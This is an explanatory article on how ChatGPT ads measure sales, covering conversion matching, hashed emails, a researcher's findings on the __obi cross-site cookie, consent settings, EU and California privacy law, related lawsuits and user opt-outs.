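OpenAI now has two reports of one order. The 2 November version of OpenAI's *Conversions API* tells shops to put the same ID on both, such as "order_12345". If the Pixel ID and event type also match, OpenAI uses the first report to arrive and ignores the other. Without a shared ID, Ads Manager could show two sales totaling $51.98. Taken literally, the rule could also discard the click reference if the report without it arrives first.

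OpenAI then checks whether she clicked within the attribution window, the period in which a click can get credit for a sale. On 24 November, OpenAI's *Conversion Setup* told advertisers to set the window to 30 days. Friday is four days after Monday, so the campaign gets credit for one conversion. If she had clicked two of the shop's ads, the later one would get all the credit.

The owner can shorten the window to 7 or 14 days in his reports without affecting his bids or his bill. According to OpenAI's *Measure Results* (26 October version), Ads Manager normally lists a sale under the day of the click and can take 24 to 48 hours to show it. If a customer clicked on Monday and ordered on Friday, the sale would count toward Monday's figures. A week that looked bad on Sunday may therefore look better by the following Friday, which gives the owner another reason not to replace his ads too quickly.

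OpenAI hasn't explained how it measures sales from a Sponsored Agent. The ad opens a chat instead of the landing page, so OpenAI would presumably have to add the click reference to the link the agent later gives the user.

### When the click reference is lost

If she instead clicks the ad on her phone and orders the samples on her laptop, the pixel on the laptop has no click reference to send because the cookie is on the phone. The reference can also be missing on a single device if the shop's website drops it from the address when redirecting her to another page.

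OpenAI can still connect the order to the ad through automatic advanced matching. When she enters her email address at checkout, the pixel finds it, removes any spaces around it and changes capital letters to lowercase. It then hashes the address in her browser, turning it into a 64-character code, and sends the code with the order.

OpenAI hasn't said exactly what it compares the code with, but it is most likely a hash of the email address on each ChatGPT account. If she uses the same address for the shop and ChatGPT, the codes match. OpenAI can then see that the account's holder clicked the ad on Monday, and credit the campaign as before. The match fails if she gives the shop a different address, or if she was using ChatGPT without logging in.

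OpenAI announced in early August that it had turned on automatic advanced matching for new pixels. It would do the same for existing pixels on 17 August unless the advertiser opted out, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT advertisers face 10 days to opt out of automatic advanced matching* (2026). Advertisers who missed the email announcement may be sending OpenAI hashed customer details without knowing it.

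OpenAI's descriptions of where the feature gets its data differ. On 26 October, its help page on results mentioned information that customers enter into website forms. A 24 October version of OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* included "recognizable forms and other sources on your website". It didn't list the other sources, so a website owner can't tell from the documentation everything the pixel may read.

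### What hashing hides

A hash hides the original data because nobody can simply run the calculation backwards. But the same input always produces the same hash, so two companies can compare hashes to find customers they share. In an example from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one hashing method always turns the made-up phone number 123-456-7890 into a code beginning 2813448c.

The FTC staff's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) argues that hashes used as matching keys are not anonymous, because data is anonymous only if nobody can ever connect it to a person again.

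Someone can also recover the original data from a hash by guessing. There are at most a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for the one that matches. In 2012 the FTC's former chief technologist, Ed Felten, wrote that this would take less time than getting a cup of coffee. By 2024 it took seconds, according to the agency. First names are even easier to guess, since a few thousand would cover most customers.

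OpenAI already has the addresses of people with ChatGPT accounts, so it doesn't need to guess them. Hashing protects their addresses from someone who intercepts the report, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from learning who placed the order. Someone who has never used ChatGPT gets more protection, because OpenAI has no address on file to match.

In its documentation, OpenAI makes the narrower claim that automatic matching doesn't send "raw customer information". That can be true even when OpenAI identifies the customer. In a case brought in 2022, the FTC alleged that the counseling service BetterHelp had given Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook could work out whose they were. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counseling and used this to target ads. An order for wood samples is much less sensitive, but with the same matching on a clinic's booking page, OpenAI could learn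 who had made an appointment.

### Estimates, and sales the ad didn't cause

Some orders match neither a click reference nor a customer. OpenAI may estimate how many of these to credit to ads from patterns in the conversions it can trace. It calls this method modeled measurement.

In a hypothetical example, a shop reports 100 orders in a month. OpenAI recognizes 60 of the buyers as ChatGPT users, and 6 of those had clicked the ad. It can't identify the other 40. If it assumed that the same share of the 40 had clicked, it would credit the ad with 4 more orders, for a total of 10. But many of the 40 may be unidentified because they don't use ChatGPT. If none of the 40 had clicked, the correct total would be 6. If the shop had spent $1,000 on the ad, each sale would appear to cost $100 but would actually cost about $167.

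OpenAI's method may be much more careful than this. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published the method or said how much of a reported total might come from estimates. The article dates the first mention of modeling to August, but an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, apparently from July, already described it.

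In August OpenAI also began reporting view-through conversions, which are sales to people who saw an ad, didn't click it and bought within a day. These people have no click reference, so OpenAI has to recognize them another way, such as by a hashed email address.

According to OpenAI's help page of 26 October, the main total includes these sales if the owner has turned on the one-day window, but according to its developer guides from November, the total excludes them. The owner can avoid this problem by adding the separate column for click-through conversions.

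Even correctly matching a click to a sale doesn't prove that the ad caused the sale. The woman might have found the shop anyway. She might also have clicked a Google ad on Thursday, in which case Google and OpenAI could both claim credit for Friday's order.

A better method is to advertise in some areas and not in others, then compare sales. If a large retailer sold 5,000 tables in cities with ads and 4,700 in a well-matched group of cities without them, the ads probably caused about 300 sales, regardless of how many Ads Manager reported. In October OpenAI was still at an early stage of testing this method with outside companies, according to Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable — and more visual*. The table maker sells too few tables to learn much from this method.

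### What OpenAI and the shop each receive

Ads Manager shows the owner only totals, as OpenAI promises users. He can see impressions, clicks, spending and conversions for each campaign, ad group and ad, and can split them by device, platform and country.

However, the shop can learn more from its own website than from the totals. The click reference in the landing page's address shows that a particular visitor came from a ChatGPT ad. Since August, Ads Manager has also let advertisers automatically add the numbers of the campaign, ad group and ad to that address. If the woman then places an order, the shop can connect her name to the ad she clicked. OpenAI hasn't shown the owner her conversation, but if the ad belongs to a group aimed at people moving to smaller homes, he can guess what she was discussing with ChatGPT. He might be wrong, because context hints only guide the matching. Online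 shops routinely track visitors from other companies' ads in this way.

OpenAI receives information about individual people and orders. Besides purchases, a shop can report that someone viewed a page or product, added something to the cart, started to pay, signed up or booked an appointment. Reports can include product names, quantities and prices. The pixel sends the address of the site, while the sample server report includes the full address of the order confirmation page.

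OpenAI now accepts more kinds of customer details than it did in the summer. The 4 August version of OpenAI's *JavaScript Pixel* told shops not to send phone numbers, even in hashed form. By November, OpenAI accepted hashed phone numbers through both routes.

| Customer detail | Pixel, 4 August | Pixel, 24 November | Conversions API, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Hashed | Hashed | Hashed |
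| Shop's own ID for the customer | Hashed | Hashed | Hashed |
| Phone number | Not allowed | Hashed | Hashed |
| First and last name | No field | Hashed | Hashed |
| Country, city and postal code | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| State or region | No field | Readable | Readable |
| IP address and browser type | No field | No field | Readable |
| Android advertising ID | No field | No field | Readable |

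All of these details are optional. The pixel needs no field for the IP address, because a browser reveals that address to any server it contacts directly.

OpenAI also encourages shops to send every conversion they are permitted to share, including those without a click reference. This helps OpenAI find sales it would otherwise miss. It also means shops can report orders from people who have never used ChatGPT.

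In November OpenAI said that it did not "currently" use data from the pixel or the Conversions API to personalize ads for individual users. A shop can opt an event out of any such use in the future, but events are included by default. OpenAI does use conversion data to improve campaigns. It could do this without profiling each customer, for example by learning which kinds of conversation tend to lead to sales, but it hasn't explained how it separates improving campaigns from personalizing ads.

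### The consent setting

The pixel's consent setting is on by default. The pixel can start reporting as soon as the page loads it, unless the shop turns the setting off or the pixel finds a record of an earlier refusal. A shop that needs permission first has to set consent to "false" before starting the pixel, ask the visitor, and change the setting to "true" if the visitor agrees.

While consent is off, the pixel doesn't report the shopper's activity. Turning consent off also deletes the __oppref and __obref cookies, according to the November guide. If she looks at three tables before consenting, the pixel doesn't report those views later.

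The setting doesn't control the shop's server, which could still report her order through the Conversions API. OpenAI tells shops to stop forwarding the browser reference if a customer withdraws consent, but each shop has to program its server to do so. The researcher who reported OpenAI's cookie in September found that the setting also doesn't stop a browser from requesting the pixel's script from OpenAI.

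## The __obi cookie and what a researcher found

OpenAI can recognize people by a click reference only if they click an ad, and by a hashed email address only if they give one to the shop. In September 2026, a researcher who publishes as Buchodi described another method that requires neither a click nor an email address. While someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI can store a cookie named __obi in their browser. The browser can then send the cookie back to OpenAI from any website that has installed OpenAI's pixel.

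Buchodi's *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* came out on 20 September 2026. Buchodi reproduced the process on an Android phone, recorded the phone's traffic with two independent methods, and checked the results against several months of other traffic. That other traffic covered 936 advertisers' pixels on 1,029 hostnames (addresses such as shop.example.com; one company can have several). It probably came from volunteers, since Buchodi's earlier *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* used phones whose users had agreed to the research.

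### From ChatGPT to a shop's website

Suppose the woman opens ChatGPT's website in Chrome on an Android phone. The site generates a random identifier and requests a token, a short signed message, from OpenAI's server. The token contains the identifier and a 64-character code for her account, and expires after 60 seconds. OpenAI doesn't encrypt these tokens, so Buchodi could read them.

Her browser then passes the token to OpenAI's ad collector, the server that receives reports from advertisers' websites. This step is needed because ChatGPT runs on chatgpt.com and the ad collector on openai.com, and browsers don't send one domain's cookies to another. The collector checks the token and stores the same identifier in her browser for a year, as the __obi cookie on openai.com.

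A few days later, she visits an online bookshop that advertises on ChatGPT. The shop's page makes her browser download the pixel's script from OpenAI, and the browser sends __obi with the request. This makes __obi a third-party cookie, which a browser sends to one company's domain while the user is on another company's site. This happens even if she has never seen or clicked the bookshop's ad. The bookshop can't read the cookie, because it belongs to OpenAI's domain.

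OpenAI must have intended the __obi cookie to work across sites, because it chose to let browsers send the cookie with requests from other companies' pages. Buchodi's browser blocked every other OpenAI cookie on the same requests.

The cookie could help OpenAI count view-through conversions (sales to people who saw an ad but didn't click it), since many of those customers won't give the shop the email address they use for ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it uses __obi for this.

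### Why loading the script is enough

Buchodi looked at four kinds of request that an advertiser's page makes to OpenAI.

| Request | Did the browser send __obi? |
|---|---|
| Download the pixel's script | Yes |
| Report an action, with the shop's reference for the browser | Yes |
| Report an action by the route meant to leave credentials out | Yes |
| Download the settings for that shop's pixel | No |

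"Credentials" here means cookies and other data that identify the browser. The last request carried no cookies, so the browser was not attaching __obi to everything it sent to OpenAI.

The script download matters most because it happens before OpenAI's code can run, so the code can't stop the browser from sending a cookie with that request. The download reveals less than a report does, since by default Chrome sends OpenAI the address of the site but not of the specific page. It still shows OpenAI that this browser has visited the bookshop.

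It also gets around the pixel's consent setting, as the developer Tim Schipper (2026) showed in *You installed OpenAI's tracker yourself*, published a day after Buchodi's study. Schipper built two web pages and opened them in Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. The browser held a stand-in for the __obi cookie, and Schipper redirected all requests meant for OpenAI to a local server so that nothing reached the company.

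The first page used OpenAI's own installation code with consent set to "false", but the browser still sent the cookie. The second page would load the script only after a click on an "accept" button. That button was never clicked during the test, and the browser sent OpenAI nothing.

Schipper's test shows that a shop can follow OpenAI's instructions exactly and still reveal a visitor to OpenAI before she has agreed to anything. To prevent this, the shop must get her permission before loading the script. The test covered only how a browser behaves, so it doesn't show what OpenAI does with the cookie.

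OpenAI could fix the problem without any changes by shops. The script comes from one openai.com server and the reports go to another. The browser sends __obi to both because OpenAI set the cookie for the whole domain. If OpenAI limited the cookie to the server that receives reports, downloading the script would no longer reveal the identifier. Setting consent to "false" would then keep the cookie from leaving the browser, because the pixel sends no reports without consent.

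### Where the cookie went

On Buchodi's phone, 12 commercial websites, using 13 different pixels between them, sent OpenAI the same __obi identifier. The sites included the pet shop Chewy, the meal-kit company HelloFresh, the education site Coursera, and Wayfair, which is also testing Sponsored Agents. Because the identifier was the same, OpenAI could tell that one browser had visited all 12 sites.

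The wider traffic contained 30 different __obi identifiers. Twelve of them appeared with more than one advertiser, and one appeared with ten. The sample is small, but it shows that Buchodi's phone was not an isolated case.

Buchodi also decoded 932 of the tokens that ChatGPT obtains before the collector sets the cookie. Of these, 736 (79%) belonged to logged-in accounts. The other 196 were anonymous, but each device kept the same anonymous code for at least 27 days. KIberblick's German analysis, *ChatGPTs Werbepixel und das __obi-Cookie* (2026), points out that logging out therefore doesn't prevent the tracking, but only links it to the device instead of the account.

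### What the pixel collected from shops' pages

The cookie can arrive with details about the customer. Automatic advanced matching, which looks for such details on the shop's pages, was on for 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting Buchodi could determine (72%). These included every credit and lending company in the traffic. OpenAI had begun turning the feature on by default in August, so the figure probably reflects the default more than what advertisers wanted.

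In the recorded traffic, 255 events contained customer details that the shop had deliberately supplied, and 685 contained details that the pixel had collected automatically. Buchodi identified the page's visible text and the site's tag manager as two of the "other sources" that OpenAI's help pages don't specify.

The pixel's largest source of email addresses was the tag manager, software that passes information to the tracking tools on a website. A page uses a function to send data to the tag manager. The pixel replaces that function with its own version, so it can collect details that the shop meant for other tools. One version of the pixel also took names and locations from the tag manager, until OpenAI narrowed the collection on 27 August.

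The pixel hashed customers' details except for their locations, as OpenAI's documentation describes. It took postal codes from forms more often than any other item, in 100 events across 28 sites. OpenAI says automatic matching sends no "raw customer information", which is therefore true only if postal codes don't count as customer information.

OpenAI does limit what the pixel collects. The pixel has a list of fields it must not collect, including passwords, card numbers, dates of birth and diagnoses. It also shortens page addresses. None of the 23,929 addresses Buchodi examined included a query string, the part after a question mark, where websites often put search terms.

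The rest of the address can be just as revealing. Suppose the woman visits a medical supplier that advertises on ChatGPT, and the page's address ends in "/wheelchairs/stroke-recovery". The pixel won't copy a diagnosis that she types into a form, but the address reveals much the same information. Buchodi found addresses that named a medical condition, and others for pages that offered help with debt or a form for people starting a lawsuit.

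OpenAI's November guide for developers mentions only the page's "origin", meaning the site's address without the part that identifies the page. Either OpenAI has reduced the data the pixel sends since September, or the guide leaves something out.

### Does OpenAI connect the visits to an account?

Buchodi's title overstates the evidence. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) reports that Buchodi never saw OpenAI match a visit to an account. The match would happen on OpenAI's servers, which outsiders can't inspect.

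The indirect evidence is strong, though. OpenAI's server puts the account code and the identifier into the same token, so the company has both for at least a moment. The same identifier comes back from the bookshop, and to link it to the account, OpenAI would only have to keep a record of which account it belonged to. OpenAI may include the account code only as a security check, but a one-year cookie sent to the ad collector is of little use for crediting ads unless OpenAI can connect it to something that happened in ChatGPT.

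OpenAI might link the visit to an ad rather than to the woman's account. It could record that it had shown the bookshop's ad to this browser, and that the same browser was later used to buy a book, without adding the visit to anything it keeps about her. Even if it did add the visit to her account, the chatbot wouldn't necessarily have access to it. The study doesn't show ChatGPT using people's shopping in its answers, and OpenAI says it doesn't currently use pixel data to personalize ads for individual users.

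An advertiser could test whether OpenAI uses the cookie to connect purchases with ads. It could recruit people who had seen its ad without clicking it, and ask them to buy something within a day using an email address they had never given OpenAI. Half would block third-party cookies, and the other half would first check that their browser held __obi. If Ads Manager credited the ad with many more sales from the second half, OpenAI would almost certainly be using the cookie this way. The test would not show whether OpenAI also stored the visits with people's accounts.

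### Who is affected

Buchodi saw the cookie working only in Chrome on Android and did not test Chrome on desktop. Schipper's experiment suggests that desktop Chrome would send the cookie if it had one, but not that ChatGPT would set it there.

The method doesn't work on iPhones, because Safari blocks third-party cookies and Chrome on the iPhone runs on the same underlying software. Schipper expects Firefox would not have sent the cookie either. People who use Chrome on Android or a computer can get much the same protection by blocking third-party cookies in the browser's settings.

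Even if the cookie is blocked, the pixel can still send a click reference or a hashed email address. In the earlier study, Buchodi also found that ads in ChatGPT came with an instruction to open their links in the app's built-in browser, which may let OpenAI see where people go after a click.

Buchodi found that about one ChatGPT session in five produced a token. The share of users who get the cookie may be higher, because it lasts for a year. If every session had an independent one-in-five chance, someone who used ChatGPT ten times would have an 89% chance of getting it. But the figure is also consistent with OpenAI having switched the system on for only a fifth of accounts, in which case the other users would never get it.

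According to Buchodi, ChatGPT's mobile website shows ads without requesting a token. This is odd because the study found the cookie on a phone. The phone may have got the cookie by loading the desktop version of the site, which Chrome on Android can do. Either way, some people who see ads on their phones won't have the cookie.

The percentages may not hold for all of ChatGPT's advertisers, because Buchodi's traffic covered only a small fraction of them, on sites that a particular group of people visited. No other researcher appears to have repeated the full test. Schipper reproduced the browser's part of it, and most of the press coverage relied on Buchodi's results.

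### Meta and Google have done this for years

The study reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, on the day it came out. According to Schipper, some commenters were angry that OpenAI was tracking ChatGPT users across the web, and others replied that Facebook and Google had been doing the same for well over a decade.

The second group is right about the technique. Meta has long combined a logged-in account, a third-party cookie and a pixel on shops' websites to connect purchases with people's profiles. OpenAI also lets Meta and Google set cookies on ChatGPT's website to measure OpenAI's marketing. The 14 November version of OpenAI's *Cookie policy* lists two Meta cookies that last 400 days and a Google cookie that lasts 24 months, so a one-year cookie is not unusual by comparison.

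Schipper considers the tracker's link to a ChatGPT account new. People tell ChatGPT things they would never post on Facebook, and the account that holds those conversations could now also identify them when they shop or look for advice about debt. Tom's Guide makes a similar point about health, money and relationships.

This argument is weaker for Google than for Meta, because people have been searching Google about their illnesses and debts for decades. Still, a search for "small dining table wheelchair" reveals less than a conversation in which the woman explains that her mother has had a stroke and is moving in. If OpenAI did connect her browsing to her account, it would often know both which pages she visited and why.

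### OpenAI's reply, and what has changed since

Buchodi wrote to OpenAI's press and privacy addresses on 14 September, six days before publishing. Buchodi described the mechanism and asked why OpenAI classified __obi as an analytics cookie, and whether someone who accepted analytics cookies but refused marketing cookies would still get it. OpenAI's support team replied that it would share the observations internally, but answered neither question. Buchodi noticed only afterwards that downloading the script was enough to send the cookie, so the message included no question about that.

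Tom's Guide also asked for comment but had received none when its article appeared. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the cookie publicly since then, even when it announced new ways to measure ads on 5 October. Diario TI's *ChatGPT probará anuncios mientras genera imágenes* (2026) summarizes that announcement in some detail, including the option to count view-through conversions, and doesn't mention __obi.

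However, OpenAI has changed its cookie policy. An archived copy of the company's *Cookie Policy* (2026) from 16 August lists __obi as the only analytics cookie, and KIberblick found the same entry in September. By 14 November the entry was gone, and the policy's section on analytics cookies was still there but listed none.

OpenAI may have stopped setting the cookie, replaced it with something else, or kept it and removed only the entry. The November policy lists several OpenAI cookies that were not in the August version, but it gives their purposes as login, security, consent and keeping the service working. Nothing suggests that any of them has the same function as __obi.

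In September Schipper noticed that OpenAI's instructions for advertisers named the two cookies that the pixel sets on the shop's own domain but not __obi. On 24 November the instructions still omitted it, and the installation code still downloaded the script from an openai.com server. If OpenAI still sets __obi as it did in September, a browser that allows third-party cookies will send it when requesting the script, before the consent setting can take effect.

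Anyone with Chrome can check whether OpenAI still uses __obi by opening ChatGPT in a fresh browser profile and looking for it among the stored cookies. Finding it would confirm that OpenAI does, but one person's failure to find it would prove little because most sessions produced no token even in September. Several people would need to try repeatedly with different accounts.

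## Consent, cookie categories and privacy law

The __obi cookie brings OpenAI information from other companies' websites. OpenAI has also been criticized in 2026 for sending data to companies such as Meta and Google. News reports often confuse the two practices, partly because OpenAI covered both in a single update to its US privacy policy on 30 April. According to The Keyword, OpenAI disclosed that it received purchase data from advertisers, shared identifiers with marketing partners, and used people's data to market its own products. Two weeks later, a lawsuit accused OpenAI of sending the topics of people's chats to Meta and Google.

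| | Sender | Recipient | Data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reports and __obi | Advertisers' websites | OpenAI | Visits, orders and identifiers | OpenAI documents the pixel, and Buchodi recorded __obi |
| OpenAI's own marketing | OpenAI | Services such as Instagram | Cookie IDs, device IDs and email addresses | OpenAI announced it |
| The Couture lawsuit | ChatGPT's website | Meta and Google | Chat topics, email addresses and identifiers | Untested allegations |

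### How OpenAI advertises itself

OpenAI buys ads on other platforms to promote ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that OpenAI emailed users to say it shared limited data, such as cookie IDs and email addresses, for this purpose. OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson said the company did not share the content of chats.

Suppose the woman uses the same email address for ChatGPT and Instagram. Meta could match the two accounts and show her an ad for ChatGPT Plus, or withhold the ad if she already subscribes. Meta would learn that she uses ChatGPT, but not that she has been asking about dining tables.

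OpenAI turned this sharing on by default for free accounts. WIRED found it on for two free accounts but not for paying users, a tiny sample, though The Keyword also reports that Plus and Enterprise subscribers are exempt. Users can turn it off under "Marketing Privacy" in ChatGPT's data controls. People who aren't logged in can opt out through a link at the bottom of the website, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI To 'Promote' Own Products Via Your Browser Cookies*.

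### The Couture lawsuit

Amargo Couture, a California resident, sued OpenAI on 13 May in federal court in Southern California, on behalf of everyone in the United States who had entered queries on ChatGPT's website. PPC Land reports that she accuses OpenAI of using Meta's pixel and Google Analytics to send those companies conversation topics, email addresses and lasting identifiers. Couture had asked ChatGPT about her health and finances in the browser she also used for Facebook and Google, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google*. A Meta cookie in that browser could therefore link the data to her Facebook account.

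Another Californian, Saje Lim, had filed a very similar case on 5 May, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reported. Lim withdrew it on the day Couture sued. The newsletter p4sc4l notes that the court had not ruled on the merits and that Lim could file again.

Republic World's *OpenAI Sued for Allegedly Sharing User Data from ChatGPT With Google, Meta* reports that Couture relies on federal and California wiretap laws and California's constitutional right to privacy. She asks for $5,000 per violation. One violation for each of a million people would come to $5 billion. Meta and Google are not defendants.

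OpenAI's cookie policy confirms that Meta and Google set cookies on ChatGPT's website, but it doesn't show that the two companies also received chat topics. They could receive them if, for example, the tracking code sent the page's title and the title described the chat. Anyone can record what the site sends today, but finding out what it sent in 2025 would require recordings from that time or the companies' own records.

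OpenAI's main defense is that Couture consented by accepting its privacy policy. In July it asked the court to dismiss the case on that ground and requested a hearing on 5 October, according to Shopifreaks (2026). Couture rewrote her complaint before Judge Marilyn Huff had ruled. *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that the new version quotes OpenAI's publicity, which called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day.

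OpenAI filed a new motion to dismiss on 19 August. It argued that its terms and privacy policy expressly tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). By early December there was no sign of a ruling.

The case may depend largely on how specific the consent had to be. OpenAI's policies mention vendors and service providers and make no exception for chats about health or money. But a user can accept that a cloud-computing company handles her prompts without expecting an advertising company to learn that she asked about a stroke. The court may also have to consider which version of the policy applied, since Couture's chats go back to 2025 and OpenAI updated the policy in April 2026.

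In a separate September lawsuit, two users allege that outside contractors reviewed millions of private conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### Is __obi for analytics or marketing?

OpenAI listed __obi as an analytics cookie until it removed the entry, and there is a reasonable case for that label. OpenAI's *Cookie Policy* describes marketing cookies as measuring campaigns that make OpenAI's own services more visible, and every cookie in that category comes from an outside company such as LinkedIn or TikTok. The __obi cookie doesn't promote OpenAI. If OpenAI uses it to measure how well ads in ChatGPT work, it is measuring part of its own service. OpenAI also says it doesn't currently use pixel data to personalize ads, and it openly listed the cookie in the policy at least five weeks before Buchodi's study.

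The case for classifying __obi as a marketing cookie starts with OpenAI's statement that analytics cookies help it understand how people use its services. KIberblick argues that this means measurement on OpenAI's own sites, whereas browsers send __obi to OpenAI from other companies' sites. OpenAI's ad collector also sets and receives the cookie. The policy listed the cookie's domains as chatgpt.com and openai.com, which was technically correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the cookie did nothing on other sites.

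The case for classifying ad measurement as marketing is stronger, because most people choose a category by its name without reading its definition. Someone who accepts analytics and refuses marketing probably wants to let OpenAI measure her use of ChatGPT but not track her across the web for advertisers. OpenAI could avoid the argument by giving ad measurement its own category and switch.

Buchodi concludes that a person who makes those choices still gets the cookie. This is likely, because OpenAI stores the analytics and marketing choices separately and every token Buchodi decoded was marked "analytics_allowed". But it isn't proven, because OpenAI could also check the marketing choice without recording it in the token. "Allowed" might also mean only that nobody had asked the person, since OpenAI promises a choice of cookies only where the law requires one.

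If OpenAI still sets the cookie, it would be simple to test whether refusing marketing blocks it. Twenty people could each accept analytics, refuse marketing and open ChatGPT once in a fresh browser profile. If refusing marketing made no difference and one session in five produced the cookie, the chance that at least one person would get it is about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰).

The argument is mostly about past use if OpenAI has stopped using __obi. But if OpenAI still uses the cookie, people can no longer look up which choice controls it, which is worse than a doubtful label. OpenAI's *쿠키 정책*, an undated Korean copy of the policy, still lists __obi as analytics, but it lacks several cookies that appear in the November English version, so it is probably an older version.

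### Consent in the European Union

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information already there. The main exception is for storage or access strictly necessary to provide a service the person asked for. The directive has no general exception for analytics, although some national regulators tolerate limited counting of a site's own visitors. ChatGPT can answer a question about tables without __obi, so OpenAI would need consent to set it in a European's browser under either label.

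The label still matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific and informed. Someone's permission to be counted as a visitor to ChatGPT would be a weak basis for recognizing them in an online bookshop. In its 2019 *Planet49* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, and that websites must tell people how long cookies last and whether third parties can access them.

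The bookshop has its own duties. *Fashion ID*, also from 2019, concerned a German clothing retailer that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. Visitors' browsers sent data to Facebook as soon as the page loaded, even if they never clicked the button or had no Facebook account. The court held that the retailer shared responsibility with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had chosen to embed the code, but was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

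OpenAI's pixel works in much the same way, and Schipper found that its consent setting comes too late to stop the browser from sending __obi. A European shop could therefore follow OpenAI's instructions and still break the law. The shop would be responsible for the transmission, and OpenAI alone for any later linking of the visit to a ChatGPT account.

A visitor's consent choice also has to reach every company that handles her data. Brian Kane of Sourcepoint, which sells consent software, warned in Digiday that "each handoff creates a potential compliance risk". For example, a visitor might refuse consent on the bookshop's banner, but the shop's server could still report her order if the refusal isn't passed on to it.

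Companies generally need explicit consent to use sensitive data, which includes health information. In a 2023 case about Meta linking people's visits to other websites with their Facebook accounts, the Court of Justice held that data about such visits can count as sensitive if it reveals something like a health condition. A page address ending in "/wheelchairs/stroke-recovery" could qualify.

OpenAI says that personalized ads are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Even without personalized ads, a shop's pixel can still report sales. If a man in Lyon asks ChatGPT about small dining rooms, OpenAI might show him a table ad chosen using only that chat. If he clicks it and buys the table, the pixel can report the order and his hashed email address. The ePrivacy rule applies to reading a cookie from his device whether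 OpenAI uses the result to choose ads or to count sales. But the absence of personalized ads makes it more plausible that OpenAI uses the data only for measurement.

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT’s image generation feature* reports that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August, with about 159 million monthly users in the EU against a threshold of 45 million. By January, European regulators will require OpenAI to open a public archive showing who paid for each ad, whom it targeted and how many people it reached, but the archive won't show which cookies measured the results.

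TechCentral.ie adds that being a search engine rather than a platform may exempt OpenAI from an EU ban on targeting ads with sensitive data. That ban is in the Digital Services Act, so the GDPR's limits on sensitive data would still apply.

### Opting out in California

American companies can usually start tracking without permission but may have to stop when someone objects. California's privacy law lets residents opt out of the sale of their personal information and of its "sharing", which means passing it on for ads based on their activity across different companies' sites.

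OpenAI's promotion of itself on Instagram probably counts as sharing. The opt-out link on its website is called "Your Privacy Choices", a title California's rules provide for such links.

The bookshop's pixel is harder to classify. The bookshop discloses the data, so the woman would have to opt out there as well as with OpenAI. If OpenAI only measures the shop's own ads, the shop can argue that OpenAI is its service provider and that it hasn't sold the data. That argument weakens if OpenAI uses the data for its own purposes. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, who treated exchanging customer data for analytics and advertising services as a sale. The table maker's three-person shop may be too small for the law to cover.

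### Wiretapping claims over pixels

California also has a wiretapping law, which forbids outsiders from learning the contents of a communication in transit unless everyone involved agrees, and forbids helping them do so. A participant can't wiretap its own conversation, so Couture has to argue that OpenAI helped Meta and Google listen in. If someone sued over OpenAI's pixel on a shop's website, OpenAI would be the outsider, and the shop could be accused of helping it.

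Federal wiretap law is usually less strict for companies than California's because it requires only one participant's consent, unless the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The shop's decision to install the pixel could therefore protect OpenAI under federal law but not under California law.

Facebook faced a similar claim over code on other companies' websites, which allegedly tracked people even after they had logged out. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2020, and the company later settled for $90 million. Health data has brought more cases:

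- In June 2026 a federal judge let a wiretap claim proceed against the pharmacy company Express Scripts over Meta's pixel. Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that the judge found the customer had sufficiently alleged that Meta collected health-related information without consent. The court has yet to decide whether that happened.
- In August 2025 a federal jury in California found Meta liable for collecting reproductive health data through code embedded in the period-tracking app Flo.
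- In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down government guidance that had applied health-privacy rules to trackers on hospitals' public web pages. Merely visiting a page about an illness, the judge reasoned, doesn't show that the visitor has it.

A case against OpenAI would probably be stronger if it relied on detailed page addresses than if it relied on __obi alone, because courts often treat what a person communicates differently from the technical data needed to deliver it.

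Privacy claims against technology suppliers can also fail early. In October a federal judge in California dismissed wiretap claims that Google had used customer-service calls to Home Depot to train its AI, according to *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (Eslinger, 2026).

### What users can do

No single setting stops all the tracking, because OpenAI can recognize people in several ways.

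| Step | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off Marketing Privacy | OpenAI sharing identifiers to promote itself elsewhere | Ads in ChatGPT, shops' reports and probably __obi |
| Refuse analytics cookies, where possible | Probably any new __obi cookie | Click references and email matching |
| Turn off ad personalization | Use of other chats and ad history to choose ads | Ads based on the current chat, and shops' reports |
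| Delete ads data | Use of past ad history and topics (full removal can take 30 days) | The chats themselves, and any new ads data |
| Block third-party cookies | __obi reaching OpenAI from shops | Click references, hashed emails and shops' server reports |
| Clear all cookies | Use of the identifiers stored in that browser | New cookies, and matching by email address |
| Pay for Plus | Ads in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's marketing cookies | Shops' reports |

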